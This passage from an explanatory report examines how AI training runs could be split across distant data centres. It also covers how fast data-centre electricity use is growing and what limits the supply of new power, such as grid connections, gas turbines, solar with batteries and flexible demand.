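Large developers already train this way. Google trained Gemini 1.5 at data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. These examples are much smaller than the runs EPRI forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) examines whether the method would still work at that scale, using a hypothetical 10 GW run.

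### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI first listed gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle for much of the year, such as Rock Springs in Maryland, which produces 2% of what it could. Twenty-three of these plants have 300 to 800 MW each to spare, or more than 10 GW in total. In its example, each plant has a data centre beside it, and 4,800 km of optical fibre connects the data centres in a ring that reaches from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. Epoch AI uses the plants to indicate how much power is available in their regions, and does not expect these particular plants to provide so much of their capacity.

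Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines spending this on a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of data. The time available for synchronisation follows from these numbers:

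- Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps.
- To finish in 100 days, the sites must process each batch in about 4.8 seconds.
- Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add at most 5% to that time, or about 250 milliseconds (ms) per step. At worst, the run would then last 105 days.
- Light in a fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal needs 24 ms to travel 4,800 km. The switches along the way add very little.
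- The gradient has 72 trillion numbers. At 16 bits each, a link that carries 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second transmits them in about 190 ms.

The total is about 220 ms, within the limit. Synchronisation could also overlap with processing, which would hide some of the delay.

A link of 6 petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but would cost little compared with the data centres it would connect. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the optical switches $120 million, or $410 million in all. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and filling them with servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

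The assumption about batch size deserves more scrutiny than the cost. Larger batches mean fewer steps and more time between synchronisations, but beyond the critical batch size, adding data to a batch does little to improve the update. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs, which suggests that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If batches in the 10 GW run could be no larger than that, each would take only 0.27 seconds, and 5% of that is 14 ms. The signal alone takes 24 ms to go round the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would be enough. The developer would have to overlap communication with computation, accept a slower run or choose sites closer together.

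The example is deliberately hard in other respects. It assumes that all the computation goes into pretraining, but in a real run of this size, much of it would go into generating artificial data and into reinforcement learning. Both are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, chips that generate attempts only need to receive a recent copy of the model, which can be a few updates old, and send back their results. Most of the chips in Beam's main reinforcement-learning stage did this, and many of them could in principle have been at other sites.

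### Synchronising less often

Sites without dedicated fibre cannot exchange gradients at every step. Training a model like DeepSeek V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years over home internet connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Several groups have therefore developed methods that require much less communication. Most build on DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023.

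With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, so the copies diverge. The sites then share the total change each has made, combine these changes into one update, and start again from the same model. DiLoCo's developers found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which reduces traffic 500-fold.

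Later versions reduce the traffic further or overlap it with training. Sites can round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. In Streaming DiLoCo, sites exchange different parts of the model in turn while training continues. These techniques introduce small errors, and few developers have tested them together at a large scale.

Unlike ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo changes the result of training. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute, and the reduction grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as many FLOP as a single site to train an equally good model. The same extrapolation gives about 1.8 times as many for 23 sites. A company that is short of power would do better to lay fibre between sites, which lengthens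 the run by no more than 5% in Epoch AI's 10 GW example. DiLoCo can make a run possible where no site has enough power, but it increases the run's total energy use.

The largest models trained over the internet are still small. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Its participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. At the end of 2025, the largest completed pretraining runs over the internet had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the training compute of the leading models. A model with 72 billion parameters was then in training on Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found. Templar had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a leading data centre.

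These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while those of the leading models have grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, these runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

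### Why developers still prefer large campuses

Large developers can afford dedicated fibre, so neither distance nor network costs force them to put a whole run in one place. They still plan very large campuses. The data-centre company Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

A single campus is simpler to run than many distant sites. Long-distance links add points of failure, and engineers have to coordinate scheduling, synchronisation and backups across all the sites. Building 23 sites also requires 23 sets of permits, hiring in 23 local labour markets, and permission to lay fibre across state lines. A campus can run any training method that works across distant sites, and it might be the only option for a new method that needs heavy communication between chips.

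Splitting a training run across several sites mainly makes it easier to get electricity. Utilities are wary of building lines and power plants for one enormous customer who might leave or go bankrupt. Smaller loads in several regions are easier to connect, and the capacity built for them is easier to resell. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. A developer can also keep adding sites after the first campus runs out of room.

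Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and to split runs only when they have no better option. For runs above 10 GW, it expects networks of sites with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that leading runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. That is far above EPRI's trend and more than twice the facility power that Colossus 2 should have by then. Microsoft is preparing for both single-site and multi-site runs. It is building a multi-gigawatt campus at Fairwater in Wisconsin and plans a long-distance network that would let its data centres in different regions train one model.

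## How fast data-centre electricity use is growing

The record for power at a single AI site has more than doubled each year, but electricity use by all data centres together is growing much more slowly. Most of that electricity still goes to ordinary computing, such as email, video streaming and online banking. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used global figures. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. By comparison, global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

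AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of AI chips, increased their electricity use by 50%. They used 155 TWh of the total, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

### Current estimates and projections

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so the IEA works out their consumption from sales of equipment, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed. Analysts count the servers that manufacturers ship each year and subtract those that have probably reached the end of their working life. They then estimate each server's average draw:

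**average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)**

Utilisation here means how busy a server is over the year, not the share of peak FLOP that a training run achieves. A server that draws 2 kW when idle and 8 kW at most averages 4.4 kW at 40% utilisation. At a PUE of 1.3, it adds 5.7 kW to the facility's draw, or about 50 MWh a year.

The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 945 TWh, including 465 TWh for AI-focused sites. It expects growth to average 14% a year, slightly less than in 2025, as shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections slow construction. Its other three cases, with different assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency and bottlenecks, range from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030 and from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035.

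Gartner (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, 447 TWh, but expects faster growth, to 565 TWh in 2026, 702 TWh in 2027 and over 1,200 TWh by 2030. It expects AI servers' use to rise from 95 TWh in 2025 to 258 TWh in 2027, and conventional servers' use to rise only from 193 to 200 TWh. *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, projects 2,354 TWh for 2035, about twice the IEA's central figure for that year.

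The United States uses nearly half of the global total. Smith and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers, estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and 22% more in 2025, and project 649 TWh for 2030. EPRI bases its projections on construction projects instead of server shipments. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that EPRI adds up existing and announced data centres, then makes assumptions about how many of the announced ones will be finished and how heavily they will all be used.

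| Estimate | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World, IEA | 485 TWh | 945 TWh |
| World, Gartner | 447 TWh | Over 1,200 TWh |
| World, AI-focused sites only, IEA | 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| United States, IEA | 224 TWh | 426 TWh |
| United States, Smith and colleagues | About 234 TWh | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| United States, EPRI, as given by Mytton | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 383–793 TWh |

The IEA and the Berkeley researchers use nearly the same method and agree to within 5% on American consumption in 2025, but their 2030 figures differ by half. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips. Customers order chips only six months to two years ahead, so shipment forecasts beyond that are much less certain. IDC, the market analysis firm that supplies Berkeley's shipment data, has cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half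 since earlier editions. It has also raised its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

The Berkeley estimate assumes that all custom AI chips designed by American companies are in the United States. This probably pushes the estimate too high, because Google rents out some of its custom chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

Even present consumption is uncertain. Gartner puts US data-centre electricity use in 2026 at 204 TWh, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. Berkeley's figure for the same year is about 302 TWh, which makes Gartner's a third lower.

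### What the estimates count

Capacity figures can make consumption look about twice as large as it is. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025. At full capacity all year, they would have used about 1,000 TWh, but their average load was 48% of capacity, so they used 485 TWh. Berkeley's figure of 649 TWh for 2030 equals an average load of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues calculate that the sites would need 148 GW of grid connections, since operators want spare capacity for failures and maintenance.

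Requests for grid connections are an even weaker guide. In January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, were asking for more than 230 GW, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. The IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of such projects to go ahead.

Estimates also differ in what they count as a data centre. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60% above the IEA's. Our World in Data explains that S&P Global includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh, or up to two-thirds of the gap. S&P Global also starts from installed capacity, so its estimate depends heavily on how much of that capacity it assumes operators use.

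AI's electricity use is even harder to separate out. The IEA counts everything inside an AI-focused data centre, including cooling and any conventional servers, while Gartner counts only the AI servers and lists cooling separately. If AI servers are assigned a share of cooling and other infrastructure in proportion to their own consumption, Gartner's 95 TWh becomes about 147 TWh, close to the IEA's 155 TWh. The growth rates differ for a similar reason. Gartner says that consumption by AI servers grew by 84% in 2025, while the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites is 50%, but the absolute increases were closer, at 43 TWh for Gartner and 52 TWh for the IEA.

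### From 30 GW of AI chips to annual consumption

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the five largest manufacturers' unit sales by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 for overhead. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives "over 10 gigawatts" from the same database, apparently for the chips alone.

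Drawing 30 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 263 TWh, 70% more than the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites. Four corrections reduce this total.

- **Growth during the year.** The 30 GW describes the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity tripled that year. With chips becoming about 1.4 times as efficient, their power needs would have roughly doubled, from 15 to 30 GW, for an average of about 22 GW.
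- **Installation.** Companies need time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. A three-month delay lowers the year's average to about 18 GW.
- **Real power draw.** An H100 is rated at 0.7 kW, so a multiplier of 2.5 implies 1.75 kW per chip. The Brookhaven measurements imply about 1.3 kW over a year, even under heavy load.
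- **Idle time.** Smith and colleagues assume that servers used for inference are less than 20% utilised at present, because operators install enough of them for the busiest hours. In their model, a server with eight AI chips averages just over 4 kW in 2026, about half of what the Brookhaven servers drew under heavy training loads.

Each row of the table adds one correction to those above it.

| Correction | Average power | Energy in 2025 |
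|---|---|---|
| None | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Growth during the year | 22 GW | 190 TWh |
| Three months for installation | 18 GW | 159 TWh |
| Measured draw instead of rated power | 14 GW | 118 TWh |
| Idle time on Berkeley's assumptions | 7 GW | 59 TWh |

Adjusting for growth and installation time alone lowers Epoch AI's figure to 159 TWh, close to the IEA's 155 TWh. The match is partly luck, because chips do not run at their full rating all year and the IEA also counts conventional equipment at AI-focused sites. But it shows that 30 GW of capacity and 155 TWh of consumption are compatible.

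The largest remaining uncertainty is how heavily inference chips are used. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle AI servers could draw half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip company supported the study's assumption of 20%. With the same number of servers, raising both idle power and inference utilisation to 30% increases projected American data-centre consumption in 2030 by a fifth, to 782 TWh.

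### Shares of electricity demand

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and AI about 0.5%, according to Our World in Data. Data centres' use grew by roughly 70 TWh that year. Global demand reached 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, after growing 3%, or about 830 TWh, so data centres accounted for about 8% of the increase. The IEA expects them to account for slightly less than 10% of demand growth to 2030, when they would use about 3% of the world's electricity. Industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles also contribute to the growth.

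Data centres used about 5% of US electricity in 2025. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes its 7% figure to an IEA review, but the IEA's own estimate of 224 TWh is only a little over 5% of US consumption. Smith and colleagues expect the share to reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

The IEA attributes about half of the growth in American electricity demand to data centres, both in 2025 and for the rest of the decade, according to The Deep Dive and Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth*. Smith and colleagues put the share at only a third for 2024 to 2030, although they expect data centres to use far more electricity than the IEA expects. They compare their estimate with a North American Electric Reliability Corporation forecast that implies all other uses will grow by 24% in six years, whereas the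 IEA expects total American demand to grow by only 2% a year. If Berkeley's projection for data centres and the IEA's for total demand were both correct, data centres would account for nearly all of the growth.

The US Energy Information Administration expects American electricity consumption to rise by 2.2% in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). That is about 90 TWh. In Berkeley's central case, data centres add 68 TWh in the same year, or three-quarters of that increase. This is possible if other uses barely grow, but it suggests that Berkeley's figures are at the high end.

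Data centres use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland, so a small global share does not rule out local shortages.

### Training, experiments and inference

The IEA writes that AI's energy consumption has shifted "decisively from training to inference", but gives no percentages. At the leading developers, research and development (R&D) probably takes a larger share than the 35% that Smith and colleagues assume for training across all AI servers in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), R&D took more of OpenAI's computing capacity than inference did in 2024, and the two took about equal shares in 2025.

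Both patterns can hold because leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of operating capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models or selects the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the electricity used by final training runs. If the five developers used half of the world's AI computing capacity and devoted half of that to R&D, their R&D would take a quarter of the world's capacity. Final runs account for 10–23% of R&D spending at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, so they would use about 2–6% of all AI computation. That share of the IEA's 155 TWh total is 4 to 9 TWh a year. The estimate treats spending, computation and electricity as proportional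 and leaves out smaller developers, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For a single run, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 0.31 TWh, which Our World in Data puts at 0.2% of AI's electricity use in 2025.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1999 the analysts Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could need half of the supply within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley soon calculated that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. From 2014 to 2016, American data centres used a steady 60 TWh a year, approximately, or less than 2% of the national total, according to a Berkeley summary reproduced by greenrisks (2026). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Huber and Mills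 also counted home and office computers.

Data-centre electricity use stayed nearly flat in the 2010s. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that computing in data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6%, to 205 TWh, because energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. Earlier studies had predicted that electricity use would at least double because they extrapolated from demand for computing without allowing for these efficiency gains.

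Forecasters could also go wrong by assuming that steady demand would last. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected that American data-centre demand would stay flat, as *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports* recounts. By the time of its next report, in December 2024, data-centre load had tripled over a decade, according to the lab.

De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, calculated that if Nvidia shipped 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, those servers would use 85 to 134 TWh a year at full load. Gartner's estimate of the electricity AI servers used in 2025 is already within that range, and its forecast for 2026 is 175 TWh. The figures are not directly comparable, because de Vries counted one year's output from one manufacturer and Gartner counts every AI server in use. But anyone who read de Vries's figure as a forecast for all of AI would also have expected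 too little growth.

Gartner's earlier forecast for AI servers appears to have been too high. In November 2024, it expected additional AI servers to need 500 TWh a year by 2027. Its current forecast for all AI servers in that year is 258 TWh, or about 395 TWh with a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure. But it has raised its forecast for all data centres in 2030, from 980 TWh (Gartner, 2025) to over 1,200 TWh seven months later.

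Forecasts for the 2030s have changed even more. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that one research firm raised its estimate for American data centres by 83%, to 194 GW, between December 2025 and July 2026.

Projections based on detailed counts of equipment have a better record. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates published between 2007 and 2021 and found only two reliable sources, one of which was Berkeley. Berkeley's December 2024 report gave a range of 325–580 TWh for American data centres in 2028, and the current central estimate for that year, 464 TWh, is near the middle. The IEA's 2025 projection has also held up, though for only one year so far. Such projections are most dependable over the two or three years for which chip orders and building sites already exist. Beyond that, they depend on shipment forecasts, which are uncertain.

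### Can efficiency keep demand flat again?

Much of the saving in the 2010s came from changes that companies can make only once. They moved work from small, poorly run server rooms to large cloud data centres, used software to run many tasks on one machine, and cut the energy used for cooling. As Mytton points out, the leading AI developers already use large, efficient facilities.

The remaining savings from cooling are small. The IEA puts the average PUE of the world's data centres at 1.38 in 2025, and at 1.13 for the largest operators' sites. If every data centre reached a perfect PUE of 1, total consumption would fall by 28%, but two years of growth at the 2025 rate would cancel the saving. Better use of servers could bring larger gains, at least if inference chips are idle as often as Smith and colleagues assume. Operators could use quiet hours for experiments or other work that can wait,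 and so get more computation from the same chips.

Efficiency is still improving quickly. The IEA finds that leading AI chips have gained 30–40% a year in performance per watt, faster than the overall gain in the 2010s, and software has reduced the energy needed per task even more. But demand for computing is also growing faster than it did then. Computing in data centres grew by about 26% a year between 2010 and 2018, almost exactly as fast as efficiency improved. In 2025, the world's AI computing capacity tripled. To keep electricity use flat at that pace, hardware would have to become three times as efficient every year.

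The IEA's High Efficiency case assumes the same demand for digital services as the central projection, but with smaller models, better software and more computing on users' own devices. Consumption in 2030 is 868 TWh in this case, only 8% below the central projection and far above today's level. Gartner's figures for conventional servers are nearly flat, which suggests that the older pattern persists outside AI. AI's electricity use would level off if its computing capacity grew only as fast as hardware efficiency, at about 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold.

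## How quickly new power can be supplied

A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre within about two years, but the power plants, transmission lines and equipment that supply it usually take three to ten years. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an IEA finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, and that 93 large sites have a projected capacity of around 50 GW.

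### Four kinds of shortage

People use "power shortage" for four problems, which have different remedies.

A region has too little generation if its power plants cannot produce enough energy over the year. Such a shortage is not the main difficulty in the United States, where many fossil-fuel plants run below capacity, according to HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), a summary of a working paper by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang. In Texas, 42% of the grid's capacity was idle half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

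A region with plenty of energy over the year can still have too little power at peak hours, because supply must match demand at every moment. Demand in Texas reached a record 91 GW on 22 July 2026. A heatwave earlier that month led PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., to call for cuts from customers who had agreed to reduce their use in emergencies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation expects the continent's summer peak to rise by more than 224 GW in ten years (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). That increase is 69% larger than the one the corporation projected a year earlier.

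A new site may also lack a grid connection, even if there is enough power at every hour. Before connecting a large customer or power plant, a grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of electricity at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. Works in Progress considers getting connected the main obstacle in America. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests submitted since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies for the projects behind it in the queue. In one extreme case, a repeated study raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened.

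Finally, an approved project may have no equipment. Manufacturers of gas turbines, transformers and circuit breakers have orders for years ahead.

A new power plant relieves a shortage of generation, but it doesn't help a data centre that has no grid connection. Batteries help at peak hours but don't increase the total energy available over the year.

### Lead times

| Project or equipment | Typical time |
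|---|---|
| xAI's 140 MW data centre in Memphis | 122 days |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre, construction only | Up to 2 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 7 years |
| Transformer | 3 to 5 years |
| New power plant, from connection request to operation | 5 years (median) |
| New transmission line | Over 10 years (average) |

The estimates for building a large data centre and a transmission line come from Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025). Anthropic reasoned that a gigawatt-scale site would need all its permits by 2026 to open in 2028, and that many of those permits take at least two years to obtain. It estimated a wait of about three years for transformers and circuit breakers. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives four to five years for transformers, up from two to two and a half years before the AI build-out.

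The five-year median wait, which Osmonbekov takes from Berkeley research, is for American power plants that opened in 2025. Developers requested connections for most of these plants around 2020, before the AI boom, so the wait for new applications could be longer or shorter. Data centres join a separate queue, but they depend on new plants getting through the queue for power plants.

New gas turbines take years to arrive because manufacturers have large backlogs. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW of turbines in the three months to June 2026 and booked orders for another 15 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). At that rate of shipment, its 69 GW backlog would take almost three years to clear, which fits the company's stated lead time of three years or more. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for delivery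 in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts lead times at five to seven years.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding gas turbine production, and Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy also plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030. But queues will shorten only if deliveries exceed new orders, and Siemens Energy expects turbine demand to stay high, perhaps until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

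Many data centres will therefore open late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50–60% of American projects to miss the one-to-two-year timelines their developers want. According to NYU DRI, nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 already faces delay or cancellation.

### Onsite gas

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of onsite gas generation may serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking shows that work has begun on only about a fifth of the American projects.

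A data centre isolated from the grid needs spare generators for breakdowns, maintenance and sudden changes in load, whereas a large grid can cover the failure of one plant with hundreds of others. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30–70% more capacity than the data centre demands, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. If the IEA's 15–27 GW is generator capacity, it could reliably serve only about 9 to 21 GW of demand. In the IEA's central projection, the world's data centres will draw an average of about 53 GW more in 2030 than in 2025, so the grid would still have to supply most of the growth.

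Works in Progress puts the cost of an efficient gas plant at about $2,500 per kilowatt, or $3.3–4.3 billion for a 1 GW site including extra capacity. According to HEC Paris, capital cost estimates for such plants are now 65% higher than projections made before 2022. The IEA doubts that onsite gas is faster on a large scale, because these plants compete for the same scarce turbines.

Onsite plants also add to emissions. If developers built and ran every gas plant they have announced at American data centres, emissions would rise by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Many of these plants are meant to be temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that owners may find it profitable to keep running them after the data centres are connected to the grid.

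xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how much time onsite gas can save. When the site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, enough for about 5,300 H100s at EPRI's figure of 1.5 kW each. xAI did not wait for a larger connection. According to Works in Progress, it installed 422 MW of gas turbines, which were to become backup generators once the grid upgrades were finished. Ostrovsky cites the 122 days in which xAI brought 140 MW online as proof that companies can add power quickly.

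The turbines reportedly had no pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed them. The timing suggests that the turbines caused the spike, but the finding does not establish how much illness resulted. Ostrovsky notes that many other data centres are far from dense housing or use existing grids.

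Developers can also save time by keeping a plant small enough to avoid a stage of approval. One developer has proposed a temporary 49.9 MW gas plant in Cardiff, just under the size that needs the Welsh government's consent, according to DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant*.

### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels need no turbines or fuel, but a data centre also runs at night. A constant 1 GW load uses 24 GWh a day. In a sunny place, panels average about 20% of their rated output, so supplying that much takes 5 GW of panels. If they power the site directly for six hours a day, batteries must supply the other 18 GWh.

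Works in Progress cites a cost of $1,300 per kilowatt for grid batteries that last four hours, or $325 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 18 GWh of batteries would cost about $5.9 billion. That is more than the gas plant with its spare generators, even without counting the solar panels. The batteries would still run out during a long cloudy spell. Gas generators could cover those days, but the developer would then have to wait for turbines again.

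HEC Paris finds a similar gap in cost. Supplying all the new demand from the 113 GW of data centres planned in the United States by 2035 would cost about $300 billion with gas and $800 billion with renewables and storage, or about $2.7 billion and $7.1 billion per GW of data-centre capacity. BloombergNEF reports that renewables have played a very small part in onsite generation because they need more land and cannot produce power on demand.

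Solar power and batteries have grown much faster as part of a grid. Between December 2020 and September 2025, the highest solar output in Texas rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW. Batteries there grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW by October 2025. Works in Progress credits much of this speed to a rule called "connect and manage", which lets a new power plant connect before grid upgrades are finished, on the condition that it switches off when lines are full.

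### Flexible demand

Data centres could make a similar bargain by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing American system could supply 76 GW of new demand if new customers cut their annual use by 0.25%. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* uses the study to challenge the view that AI requires an expensive expansion of the power system.

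A simplified example shows why such a small cut can free so much capacity. Suppose a grid can reliably supply 100 GW, and demand exceeds 90 GW for only 40 hours a year, averaging 95 GW in those hours. The grid can supply a new 10 GW load in full during the other 8,720 hours. During the 40 busiest hours, total demand would exceed the limit by 5 GW on average, so the new customers would have to use 200 GWh less. That is 0.23% of the 87,600 GWh they would otherwise use in a year.

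The 0.25% of a year in the Duke estimate is about 22 hours at full power. Works in Progress describes this as disconnecting for 22 hours, in stretches of a few hours at most. Ostrovsky describes partial shutdowns, which would spread the same reduction over more hours.

The loss would be small for AI training. Even if all 22 hours fell within one 100-day run, the run would finish less than a day late. A developer could also keep training on battery power during those hours, since batteries cost about half as much per kilowatt as a gas plant. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030 anyway, partly because AI servers' load can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

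But 76 GW is an estimate of spare generating capacity, not of connections ready to use. The estimate assumes that new customers reliably cut their use in the right hours, that future peaks resemble past ones, and that the lines around each site can carry the extra power. Twenty counties account for 60% of the planned capacity that HEC Paris counted, so spare capacity elsewhere may be of little use to developers.

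The estimate also requires existing plants to generate much more electricity. A 76 GW load that ran for all but 0.25% of the year would use about 664 TWh, slightly more than Berkeley's projection for all American data centres in 2030. Much of that would come from gas and coal. HEC Paris warns that using up spare capacity leaves the grid less protected in extreme weather, although its researchers did not model individual hours and could not measure this risk.

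Grid operators also have to trust that data centres will cut their power use when they have promised to. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that planners assume every large customer will draw full power at peak demand because they cannot verify promises to use less. EPRI is testing flexible data centres with Google, Oracle, Nvidia and several utilities, and the company Verrus has demonstrated rapid cuts at a 70 MW test site. Both projects are small compared with 76 GW. The article's author advises Emerald AI, a participant in the EPRI trials, and so has an interest in the idea.

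### What developers can afford to pay

AI developers can pay far more for electricity than they usually do. A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and $1.3 billion at $150.

The data centre itself costs much more. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site at Abilene will cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress, or at least $33 billion per GW. Epoch AI estimated that a 10 GW training network would cost $240 billion, or $24 billion per GW. For simplicity, the table spreads each figure evenly over five years, which suits chips better than buildings, and adds the cost of electricity.

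| Capital cost per GW | Capital cost per year | Yearly total at $50 per MWh | Yearly total at $150 per MWh | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.2 billion | $6.1 billion | 17% |
| $33 billion | $6.7 billion | $7.1 billion | $8.0 billion | 12% |

Tripling the price of electricity therefore raises the total cost by less than a fifth, but delay costs more. A fully equipped 1 GW site that stood idle for a year would waste $4.8–6.7 billion of capital. An onsite gas plant with spare generators costs $3.3–4.3 billion and lasts far longer than the chips, so it can be worth buying even if the developer needs it for only a year or two.

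Ostrovsky concludes from the low cost of energy relative to hardware that companies willing to pay for chips will probably find a way to pay for power. In December 2025, Epoch AI made a similar case in a newsletter titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*

Paying more does not always get a developer power sooner, however. Most American grid operators handle connection requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them, so a developer cannot buy an earlier place. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. This would move the winners ahead of other projects, but the grid would still need the same upgrades. Similarly, a higher bid for a gas turbine changes who gets the next one, but not how many the factories can deliver next year.

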